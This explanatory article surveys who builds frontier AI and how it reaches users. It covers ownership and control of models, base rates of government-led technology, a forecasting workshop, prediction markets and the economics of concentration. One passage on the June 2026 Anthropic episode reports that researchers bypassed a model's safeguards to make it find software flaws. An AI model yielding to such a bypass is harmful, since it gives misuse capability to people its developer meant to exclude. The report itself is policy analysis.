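# Who will build advanced AI, and how will it reach people?

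## What is being forecast, and who builds and supplies advanced AI today?

Most forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) concern dates and abilities, such as the year a machine will match a human expert at a given job. A smaller literature covers who will build the most capable systems and how those systems will reach users. As of late 2026, a few private companies build most of these systems, and most people use them through a website or an app that runs on company servers. This could change if a government took over the work, several countries jointly funded one system, or developers who publish their models for anyone to download caught up with the companies that keep theirs private.

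People who write rules for AI have to make assumptions about who will build it, and many leave those assumptions unstated. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is more open than most. He proposes that companies report their largest training projects to governments, and perhaps later seek approval for them, while an international agency checks that each country complies. He thinks this is workable because the equipment is so expensive and visible that regulators can concentrate on "5-10 of the biggest companies in the world". He concedes that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if making models bigger stopped improving them, if better algorithms made giant data centres unnecessary, or if developers learned to train one model across many scattered sites.

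How a system reaches its users matters to a regulator for a similar reason. An order to withdraw a dangerous model works while one company runs it on its own servers, but no single company can withdraw the model once thousands of people have copied it to their own machines.

### How developers make and run a model

Advanced AI here means general-purpose AI models, which can write, answer questions, make images and produce software, whereas older AI did one narrow job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes a model as a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. The connections between units have numerical strengths, called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes on an immense number of examples. The model's knowledge comes from this training and is stored in the weights, so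 anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help.

AI models are trained in stages. Pre-training gives a model its broad knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, partly through human feedback, and needs less computing power but more labour. Computing power, usually called compute, is often measured in operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic. Belfield puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, ten thousand times that of GPT-2. He reports that by 2024, 10<sup>26</sup> operations had become a standard threshold above which regulators wanted extra scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

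Inference means running a trained model, for example to produce a holiday itinerary. It also needs compute, and it has needed more since developers began building reasoning systems, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. A developer with a very large number of users therefore keeps paying for chips long after training ends.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* defines the term by comparison with "today's most advanced models", so a model can stop being a frontier model without changing.

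Developers give outsiders access to their models in two basic ways. With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's or a cloud company's servers, and people reach it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The provider can monitor and limit requests, and can withdraw the model. With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them. Companies also use some models in-house, before release or instead of it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that outsiders know especially little about this internal deployment.

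Two techniques reduce the need to own a giant data centre in order to build a strong model. Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is cheap, and some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples, but it needs a stronger model to copy from, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself. Decentralized training trains one model on computers at many sites, connected by ordinary internet links.

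An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using software, accounts or money on someone's behalf. Developers build one by giving a model tools, such as a web browser and a memory, and code that lets it plan and act repeatedly. Manus, a popular agent, can search the web, write software and buy things online. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act and directly affect the systems around them.

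### The developer and the delivery channel

Forecasts of this kind cover who will build advanced AI and how it will reach people. The possible developers usually fall into four groups, including private companies and state projects. A private company raises money from investors and customers and makes its own decisions. In a state project, a government decides whether training starts and stops, and acquires the resulting model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three ways a government could do this: nationalize existing developers, set up its own project, or partner with companies.

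A consortium is a joint project of several companies, states or both, with shared funding and decisions. Proposals differ widely. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, with pooled public money. The finished weights might then pass to licensed companies or agencies in each member country. *Taking control* (2023) proposes a closed, heavily guarded institution that would be the only project in the world allowed to do advanced AI research, so its members would have no rivals.

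The last group is open-weight developers. The category is slightly awkward because most of the important ones are also companies. They differ from other companies in that they release their models' weights, which suggests that ownership is a poor way to sort developers.

The other part of the forecast is how people will use advanced AI, which could be as a hosted service, on their own devices, or through agents that act for them. These overlap, since an agent runs on a model that may be on a company's server or on a laptop. Agents still warrant a separate forecast because whoever controls an agent controls actions as well as answers. Their use rose sharply in 2025, and Casper and colleagues report that OpenClaw, an agent program, and its offshoots became the fastest-growing open source projects in history.

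Knowing who developed a model doesn't tell you how people use it. People can run open-weight models on their own machines, but much of their use is through companies that host them. Fireworks, one such company, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a day in August 2026, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. That is twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March.

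### Five decisions behind the word "ownership"

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that asking who owns an AI developer obscures the real issues, which are "custody, release authority, access controls, and ultimate decision rights". A government can gain a good deal of each without buying any shares. The article describes China as a country where the state can make a private company behave like a national asset while leaving it formally independent.

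Control can be split into five questions: who pays, who may start or stop training, who holds the weights, who decides on release, and who sets the terms of use. The table shows the typical answers. It includes a mixed case, soft nationalization, in which government control over AI companies increases step by step while the companies remain privately owned.

| Form | Who pays | Who may start or stop training | Who holds the weights | Who decides on release | Who sets the terms of use |
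|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private company, hosted access | Investors, lenders, customers | The company | The company, often on a cloud firm's machines | The company | The company |
| Private company under soft nationalization | Investors and customers, plus government contracts | The company, perhaps after notice to the government or with its permission | The company, under state security rules | The company, with a government power to delay or block | The company and the government, often in dispute |
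| State project | Taxpayers, perhaps with company partners | The government | The government | The government | The government |
| Consortium | Members, from a common fund | A joint governing body | The joint body, or licensed bodies in member countries | The joint body | The joint body, perhaps with national licensees |
| Open-weight developer | Investors or a parent company | The developer | Anyone who downloads them | The developer, once and for good | In practice each user, or the firm that hosts a copy |

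The rows are simplifications, and real projects will mix them. Belfield's preferred option, a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, combines elements of three rows.

Events in June 2026 show how a company and a government can make different decisions about who gets access to a model. On 9 June, Anthropic, a privately owned American company, released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government sent a letter citing national security and ordering the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including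 its own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify flaws in software. Anthropic objected that weaker models, including some from its competitors, could find the same flaws, but it trained a new filter that by its own figures blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), on 26 June the government approved a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

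The episode appears to have changed who made two of the five decisions. Anthropic kept paying for everything, and neither of its statements mentions an order to stop training or hand over the weights. The terms of use became partly a joint matter, since the new filter came out of work with the government and Mythos 5's users needed official approval. The company lost control of the release decision for nearly three weeks, although its shareholders were the same on 13 June as on 11 June.

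The order was formally an export control on foreigners, and Anthropic itself chose the complete shutdown because it saw no other way to comply. But the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, later wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), and companies do not normally need approval for a product they have already launched. This may have been an accident or the start of a licensing system; OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request in the same month. Anthropic could take a model away from what it described as hundreds of millions of people because the model ran on servers it could control. If it had published the weights on 9 June, the order would have achieved very little.

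### The developers in December 2026

The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field. The Center for American Progress also counts Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among the American developers of frontier models. Elon Musk's xAI is another major developer. *四位掌权者，四种命运*, a Chinese survey of the big American developers by 钛媒体, describes xAI's merger with Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

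Private money pays for nearly all advanced AI development. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* compares more than $109 billion of American private investment in AI in 2024 with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The sums have since grown much larger. Parekh's *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. It values Anthropic, which is publicly traded, and OpenAI, which is still private, at well over a trillion dollars each.

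Which company is ahead depends on the test. Parekh gives OpenAI and Anthropic identical model scores and calls the frontier a two-horse race. On Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from anonymous models and vote for the better one, Google held the top three places for the week of 16 to 22 November. Meta came fourth, and Anthropic's newest entry, Claude Fable 5.2, came seventh, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

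The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, several of which publish their models' weights. 哈佛商业评论's *国内谁最可能对标Anthropic* (2026), a comparison of Chinese companies with Anthropic, treats DeepSeek's open, low-cost approach as an attempt to redefine the rules of the competition. The highest-ranked Chinese model on Arena that week, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came 22nd with 1,488 points, against 1,527 for the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The gap is narrower than the ranks suggest, since under the usual Elo formula, also used for chess ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the leader about 56 times in 100. The votes reflect preferences, though, and are a poor guide to how well a model handles a job that takes days. Casper and colleagues, who rely on common benchmarks, estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to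 12 months, depending on the ability in question.

No state project or consortium is publicly known to be among the leaders. Public rankings are also incomplete because companies keep some stronger models unreleased. Parekh writes that some insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI fear what their own models can do.

Hosted services are far ahead in number of users. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that OpenAI's ChatGPT app had reached a billion monthly users by June 2026, as TechSpot reported in *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). In November, OpenAI's head of consumer products, Adam Fry, gave a total of 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). The first figure is an outside estimate for the app and the second is the company's own, so together they don't show a reliable trend.

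## What do past technologies and forecasters say about who will build it?

Private companies lead AI development in late 2026, but the US government ran some of the largest technical projects of the last century, including the atomic bomb and the Moon landings. Forecasters who want to know whether AI will go the same way often start with a base rate, in this case the share of important technologies that a government controlled when they first worked, and then consider what is specific to AI. Most published estimates are about the US government, and few give a probability for an international consortium or an open-weight developer.

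### Counting past technologies

An exploratory study of whether the US government will control the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability, uses a modified version of a list that policy researcher Bill Anderson-Samways compiled in 2023. The modified list covers 1880 to 2023 and contains 27.5 technologies that resemble AGI in some way. Some are general-purpose technologies, which have many uses and spread through the whole economy.

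The author counts the US government as in control if it could make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment just before the first success. Scores run from 0 for no government control to 1 for government control, and almost all of them come from Anderson-Samways's research. The automobile (1886) and the laser (1960) score 0, and the first synthetic virus (2002) scores 1. The electronic computer (1943) scores a third because several developers contributed to it. The scores add up to 7.7, so the base rate of government control is 7.7 / 27.5, or 28%.

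The author also split the cases by period and by cost. War means the two world wars and the Cold War. A project counts as expensive if it would cost more than a billion dollars today, after scaling for the growth of the economy.

| Cases | Score for US government control | Number of cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.7 | 27.5 | 28% |
| War or cold war | 5.37 | 15.5 | 35% |
| Peace | 2.33 | 12 | 19% |
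| Expensive | 3 | 8 | 38% |
| Cheaper | 4.7 | 19.5 | 24% |

Because AI research is costly, the author suggests that expensive cases might deserve three times the weight of the others. Counting each of them three times gives:

(3 × 3 + 4.7) / (3 × 8 + 19.5) = 13.7 / 43.5 ≈ 31%

This moves the estimate by only three or four points, and even a very large weight could not raise it above 38%, the rate among the expensive cases alone. A similar exercise for war used a Metaculus forecast that gave AGI a 56% chance of arriving within ten years. The base rate is 20% if those years are peaceful and 30% if they bring a cold war between the United States and China.

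All these differences are small compared with the noise in the data. Even if the 27.5 cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 15% to 47%. The 15-point gap between war and peace has a standard error of about 17 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The war years mostly fall in one stretch of history, so other features of those decades might explain the gap. Scoring one of the three expensive government projects as private would lower the weighted figure from 31% to 25%.

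The choice of cases is also open to dispute. The list omits CRISPR gene editing and the F-35 fighter, though the author acknowledges that both are important. One reader objected that the list includes the Standard Model of particle physics but not relativity, and that it puts all of nanotechnology alongside a single virus experiment. The author shared the concern but thought the list was still informative on average.

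Deciding when a technology was invented is harder. The study treats the aeroplane as private because the Wright brothers had no government affiliation, although armies soon became major customers. The same reader pointed out that this approach would make AI a private invention too, since a few academics worked out neural networks decades ago with little government involvement. The author replied that nobody knows whether the decisive step towards AGI will be a scientific idea or a huge feat of engineering. The US Navy did fund Frank Rosenblatt's early neural network, the perceptron, so whether AI counts as a private invention also depends on whether funding counts as control.

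A second dataset, which Anderson-Samways later compiled with Delaney, gave very different results. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025) covers 35 American innovations in five groups. Government-led projects built 23% of the past AI systems, 40% of the general-purpose technologies, 57% of the technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, 63% of the ambitious scientific projects and 78% of the megaprojects. A statistical tool that weighted the groups equally gave an estimate of 59% for advanced AI, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%.

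The megaproject figure is twice the 38% for expensive technologies in the earlier study, partly because the cost threshold is higher. A megaproject had to cost more than 0.1% of US GDP, or about $30 billion today. Leading AI companies have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to compute, so on cost alone AI belongs with the megaprojects, which the government usually led. But private investors are paying for AI, which makes it an exception to the pattern and a reason to doubt that cost by itself leads to government control.

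### What eleven forecasters concluded

The 35 cases were background for a forecasting workshop run by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Eleven people took part, from an initial list of 82. Six were professional forecasters, and the other five were experts on US AI policy whose experience included the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two major AI companies.

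The question was about the first AI system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving AI algorithms, which Anderson-Samways and Delaney call AIR-10. In principle, researchers could test a system by giving some teams ten weeks without modern AI and other teams one week with the system. Judges would compare the results without knowing which team produced them.

Participants assumed that an American developer builds AIR-10 by the end of 2035, and estimated the probability that a government-led project builds and acquires it. As with a state project, a project counted as government-led only if the government both controlled training and acquired the finished model. A law that only required companies to hand over copies of militarily important models would not count, because the government would have had no say in training. A presidential power to halt a company's training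 run would not count either if the government never acquired the model.

The three-hour workshop followed the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). It is a variant of the Delphi method, an older way of questioning panels of experts, but doesn't require consensus. After some training in judging their own uncertainty, participants privately entered their forecasts and reasons. The organisers then revealed everyone's entries under pseudonyms and showed the group the historical cases. A facilitator from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, led a discussion. Participants could revise their numbers throughout, and the organisers averaged the final ones.

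The average was 34%, with the forecasters averaging 28% and the policy experts 40%. People who have worked in or around government may know something the forecasters don't, or they may just find government action easier to imagine. With five people in one group and six in the other, the gap may not mean much. Participants also gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the estimate of an ideal forecaster with all the available information. These ranges averaged 11% to 61%.

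Participants split the total among five routes:

- **A government-led consortium (14%).** The government coordinates two or more labs. Four participants thought it would not want to pick a winner among the companies. Others noted that a consortium might need little public money, though rivalry between companies could make it hard to run.
- **A private contractor (9%).** One company voluntarily builds the system under contract. It would gain funding and perhaps legal protection, and it might fear harsher measures if it refused.
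- **A government lab (4%).** Four participants objected that government labs are far behind industry in compute and especially in talent.
- **Nationalization (4%).** The government moves a private project into its own lab partway through. Two participants thought it more likely to step in after training, once it had seen impressive results. The historical data contained no example of this route.
- **Legal compulsion (3%).** The government forces one company to build the system. Five participants thought this would become more likely if a military rival developed very advanced AI. Companies are already trying to build such systems, however, so compulsion may be unnecessary.

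These add up to 34%. The remaining 66% includes futures in which the government takes over a finished model or regulates companies heavily, so it is not the probability that companies stay free of government control. Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a system after someone else had built it. The forecast also leaves out futures in which another country builds advanced AI first or nobody builds it by 2035.

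Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project if there is one. This implies about a 16% chance of a military or intelligence project overall. Four participants pointed out that national security would be the main reason to start a government-led project. Others thought that the Department of Energy was better equipped, or that military control might exclude the foreign researchers the leading labs depend on.

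After the discussion, eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts because of the historical cases, but generally by small amounts, and the initial forecasts explained about 90% of the variation in the final ones. The two participants with the lowest final forecasts became less certain, with one widening their range from 2–16% to 0–35% and the other from 0–25% to 1–40%.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney found only two studies supporting the Delphi method's accuracy over such long periods, and the IDEA protocol is too new for its long-run accuracy to have been assessed. The 34% is best treated as a summary of informed opinion. Its main advantages over most other forecasts are its precise definition and list of reasons.

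### Markets and the meaning of "control"

Other forecasts come from websites that collect predictions from the public. Metaculus combines the estimates of its users. Kalshi is an American exchange where traders bet real money, and Manifold runs similar markets with play money. A contract that pays a dollar if an event happens and costs 40 cents implies a probability of about 40%.

Metaculus opened the question *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) in June 2025. Kalshi has a similar contract, and PredictMarketCap (2026) and Octagon AI have reported its price. Manifold has a question on several companies, *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, which distinguishes "hard" from "soft" nationalization, and one on Anthropic alone, *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027*.

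| Platform | Event | Deadline | Probability and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | The US government takes control of any US AI company or project | Before 2029 | 20% in November 2025, 23% in June 2026 |
| Kalshi, via PredictMarketCap and Octagon AI | The US government takes "operational control" of any private AI company or project | Before 2030 | 37% in March 2026, 40% in June 2026 |
| Manifold | The US government takes "functional control" of Anthropic | End of 2027 | 14% in April 2026 |
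| Manifold | "Hard nationalization" of any frontier AI company | 1 January 2030 | 47% in September 2025 |
| Manifold | "Soft nationalization" of any frontier AI company | 1 January 2030 | 78% in September 2025 |

Metaculus also has a question about which kind of group will develop the first "transformative AI". Anderson-Samways and Delaney reported in 2025 that forecasters gave a "government project" a 13% chance.

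The deadlines explain some of the differences. Metaculus users gave 23% for the two and a half years from June 2026 to the end of 2028. If the risk stayed constant, an extra year would raise this to about 31%, still below Kalshi's 40%. But Kalshi's price calls for some caution, because traders had exchanged only 419 contracts, and in April the price fell nine points and recovered within two days for no identifiable reason.

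Prediction market prices can also swing on political news. According to Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence*, the implied probability that the US government would take a stake in OpenAI before 2027 rose from 18% to 64% in three days in June 2026, the same month that Deutscher (2026) reported on the idea in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*. Under Kalshi's *COMPANYSTAKE* contract terms, which cover bets of this kind, a bet can pay out when the buyer purchases shares or even just announces a purchase, whether or not it gains any say over what the company trains or releases.

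Traders' forecasts can also recover quickly after a dramatic event. When the US government declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in 2026, the company's predicted value at its stock market launch fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion. It recovered within a day or two, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. One explanation was that traders expected Anthropic to win on appeal.

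Most of the variation in the table probably comes from differences in definitions. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to suspend its two newest models, is a useful test.

By the workshop's definition, the government did not take control, since the order, as Anthropic described it, covered only access to the models.

Manifold's definition of soft nationalization requires a company to meet at least two of three categories: management, operations and finance. Government appointees with votes on the board would count under management, and government ownership of more than 25% of the voting shares would count under finance. The June order arguably meets the operations category, which includes a requirement for government approval of any foreign customer, but it meets neither of the others. The answer is therefore still no, though one further measure, such as a permanent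 government liaison inside the company, could change it. The market covers several companies, but its criteria for soft nationalization name only OpenAI, so a strict reader could say that nothing done to Anthropic counts.

Manifold's market on Anthropic uses the broadest definition, in which functional control includes the power to override the company's leadership on deploying AI models. The June order literally meets this definition, because the government overrode a deployment decision. But the market's examples include nationalization and court-ordered receivership, which suggests that its creator had something larger in mind. Traders could reasonably disagree about whether the order counts.

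A policymaker can therefore learn very little from "a 40% chance of a government takeover" without knowing how "takeover" is defined. Under strict definitions, forecasters mostly think private companies will keep control of their models. When the definition was loose enough to include licensing and government liaisons, play-money traders on Manifold thought government control was more likely than not.

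### How earlier predictions have fared

The best-known forecast of a government project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no startup could handle superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and that national security agencies would take over.

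As of December 2026, no project of this kind was publicly known. The deadline has not passed, so the forecast could still come true. In mid-2026, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marked the forecast as open because national security involvement was growing but no project had begun.

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviewed Aschenbrenner's record up to 21 May 2026 and found that most of his technology and infrastructure forecasts had come true or were on track, but most of his political proposals had not been carried out. The leading labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry, to start the project.

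Two of his wrong predictions bear on who builds AI. He expected open-source models to fade, but according to a running tally that a reader posted under *How did Leo do*, another review of the essay, the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen were three to six months behind the frontier. He also expected AI revenue to reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, but the same review gave $60 billion as the best figure in the spring. Private investment continued anyway, and the companies did not need a government to pay for their data centres.

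The phrase "some form of" is also vague enough that the forecast could be hard to judge in 2028. A formal partnership in which companies give the government early access to their models might meet Aschenbrenner's description, but it would fail the workshop's test. Anderson-Samways and Delaney add that overconfident claims about an imminent American project could be self-fulfilling if they lead other countries to start their own.

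In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, the US government has a close partnership with the leading American developer by 2027 and controls key decisions about training and deployment. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project judged that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace on quantitative measures. At that rate, an event that the scenario places two years after publication would happen about three years after it.

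Political events can move at a different pace. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* assessed 53 of the scenario's predictions in April 2026 and rated 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Four were behind, and the rest were still emerging or not yet testable. The tracker listed the Defense Department's dealings with AI companies among the developments that were ahead of schedule.

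By December 2026 the government had intervened in deployment, both in the Anthropic case and when OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. There was no public sign that it controlled training, and its dealings with Anthropic had looked more like a dispute than the close partnership in the scenario. FutureSearch, a forecasting group, found an unnerving number of parallels between the scenario and real events, but noted that a story is hard to grade because nobody can count all the details it got right or wrong.

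Four workshop participants had argued that if AIR-10 came within a few years, the government would be too slow to build it first. By that reasoning, faster AI progress should lower the workshop's 34% forecast, and FutureSearch reported that in April 2026 two of the scenario's authors moved their own timelines about a year and a half earlier. The events of June 2026 are a reason to raise the forecast, because they show that the government can act against a leading company within days of a release. But the government can stop a release with one letter, while to lead a project it would need staff, chips and authority over training before the decisive model exists.

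## Why do a few private companies lead, and will that last?

Private companies already have the chips, staff and money that a government would need to lead an AI project. Few companies compete at the frontier because developing a model is very expensive, while each extra use is fairly cheap. Development costs could reduce the number of competitors further, or could exceed what private investors are able to fund.

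### Fixed costs and natural monopoly

Let F be the cost of developing a model, c the cost of running it once (to answer a question, say) and q the number of uses. The average cost of a use is then

F/q + c

F stays the same however many people use the model, so the average cost falls as q rises. In the table, F is $1 billion and c is 1 cent. The table compares one company serving a whole market with two companies that each develop a model and split the market equally.

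| Total uses | Average cost, one company | Average cost, two companies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 11 cents | 21 cents |
| 100 billion | 2 cents | 3 cents |
| 1 trillion | 1.1 cents | 1.2 cents |

Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one company can serve all of it more cheaply than two or more could. Every market in the table meets this definition, since a second company has to spend another $1 billion. But that extra spending nearly doubles the cost per use in the smallest market and adds only about 9% in the largest.

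How many companies survive depends on what customers pay. If the price of a use is p, the whole market earns q(p − c) a year above running costs. If each company must also spend F a year on development, the market can support at most

n = q(p − c) / F

companies. A market that earns $60 billion above running costs has room for six companies that each spend $10 billion a year. If development costs triple and the market doesn't grow, it has room for two.

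Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, see "a growing force towards natural monopoly" because spending on compute for frontier models had been rising about threefold a year. But better models also enlarge the market, and they thought it unclear whether the spending or the market would grow faster. One company's accounts suggest that the market has grown faster so far. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times that of a year earlier, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

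Prices matter as much as market size. If rival models are interchangeable, Bertrand competition sets in: companies undercut each other until p equals c, and nobody recovers F. Korinek and Vipra thought the leading labs were close to this in late 2024. By the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic was earning $11.6 billion in revenue against $5.6 billion in compute costs, so at least some customers were paying well above c. The size of the compute bill also suggests that c is no longer trivial, which weakens the advantage of scale because every company pays c on every use.

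Outsiders can only estimate F. Korinek and Vipra cite a training compute cost of $130 million for Gemini Ultra, a Google model from 2023, while Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, cites $192 million. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, put the cost of a current frontier run in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Such figures usually cover the final training run but not trial runs or salaries.

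Equipment costs far more. The four largest American cloud companies planned about $325 billion of capital spending for 2025, and Zhang and colleagues cite forecasts above $500 billion for 2026. Chips and related equipment make up around 80% of the cost of a data centre. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

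Compute also attracts staff. Korinek and Vipra report that the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022, partly because researchers want to work where they can use the chips. A university or government lab would have to secure both compute and staff at once.

### Why no company has taken the whole market

Some customers can switch easily. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer, a buyer changes models by editing one line of text. Zhang and colleagues used its weekly sales to measure how fast a model loses value. The median frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer models from other developers took about four fifths of the lost share.

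This stops a company from relying on one good model, but it also hurts newcomers, who have to pay F again and again. What a developer learns from one model and carries into the next lasts much longer, so an established developer starts each round with an advantage. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this carried-over capability loses 40 to 50% of its value a year.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch models. The data don't include large enterprises with negotiated contracts, and even on OpenRouter, frontier models lost share at different rates depending on the use. In programming, a frontier model's share halved in nine weeks. In role-play that took seven months, and in translation the share didn't fall.

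Broader measures also show the market becoming less concentrated. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal companies score 2,000. For AI inference, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the index fell 54% in three years, from 4,558 to roughly 2,090. OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%, and the combined share of the top four companies fell from about 95% to 81%. The paper calls the market "moderately concentrated", which fits the American merger guidelines of 2010. The 2023 guidelines lowered the threshold for "highly concentrated" from 2,500 to 1,800, so the market is still highly concentrated by that standard.

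New companies can enter if they have enough money. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and its model Grok-2 ranked among the top three 17 months later. Chips were available to other entrants too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. It also finds that demand for inference is growing much faster than supply, which would make it harder for another company to do what xAI did.

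Three things could still tip the market towards one or two companies. The most familiar is the advantages a company has beyond the model itself. Taboga lists bundling with other products, the difficulty of switching, trust and the capacity to serve many users, and illustrates their value with a stock market episode. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, shares in its rivals Zhipu and MiniMax fell by 35% and 17% in three days. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also build models but have large businesses around them, fell by about 1%. Other news affected the markets on the same days, so the comparison is only suggestive. But Moonshot soon had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the capacity to serve them.

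Secrecy can also protect a leader. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyzes a theoretical market in which an incumbent's rival must pay a fixed cost to enter. The incumbent can keep the rival out by committing to a low price or by limiting how open its model is, but only limiting openness lets it keep charging a monopoly price. Consistent with this, the leading labs became much less willing to publish their methods after ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

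The most serious possibility is what Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop, in which a lab with better internal models can develop the next one faster, and its lead may keep growing. Anthropic said in its October 2026 share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

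Acceleration concentrates the market only if one lab speeds up more than the others, and OpenAI seems to be speeding up as well. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the errors OpenAI's models make in predicting text, measured before post-training, have been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022 to 2025. With two companies accelerating and a third, Google, topping some rankings, no company has clearly pulled away, though one could do so quickly.

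### What it costs to catch up

Falling training costs help followers catch up with the leaders. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. If the first company to reach some capability spends $1 billion on training, a follower who starts t years later needs $1 billion / 6<sup>t</sup>. CNAS, an American think tank, had earlier estimated a smaller fall in cost of 1,000-fold in five years, or about fourfold a year, even though it also counted cheaper hardware.

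| Years after the first result | Cost at sixfold a year | Cost at the CNAS rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $170 million | $250 million |
| 2 | $28 million | $63 million |
| 3 | $5 million | $16 million |

Small followers probably won't do this well. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help little or not at all in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. A follower with a thirty-sixth of the compute may therefore get less than the full benefit. It also has to learn what the improvements are, which the leaders keep secret, and pay for its own experiments. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for its base model left out earlier research, and analysts later doubted it.

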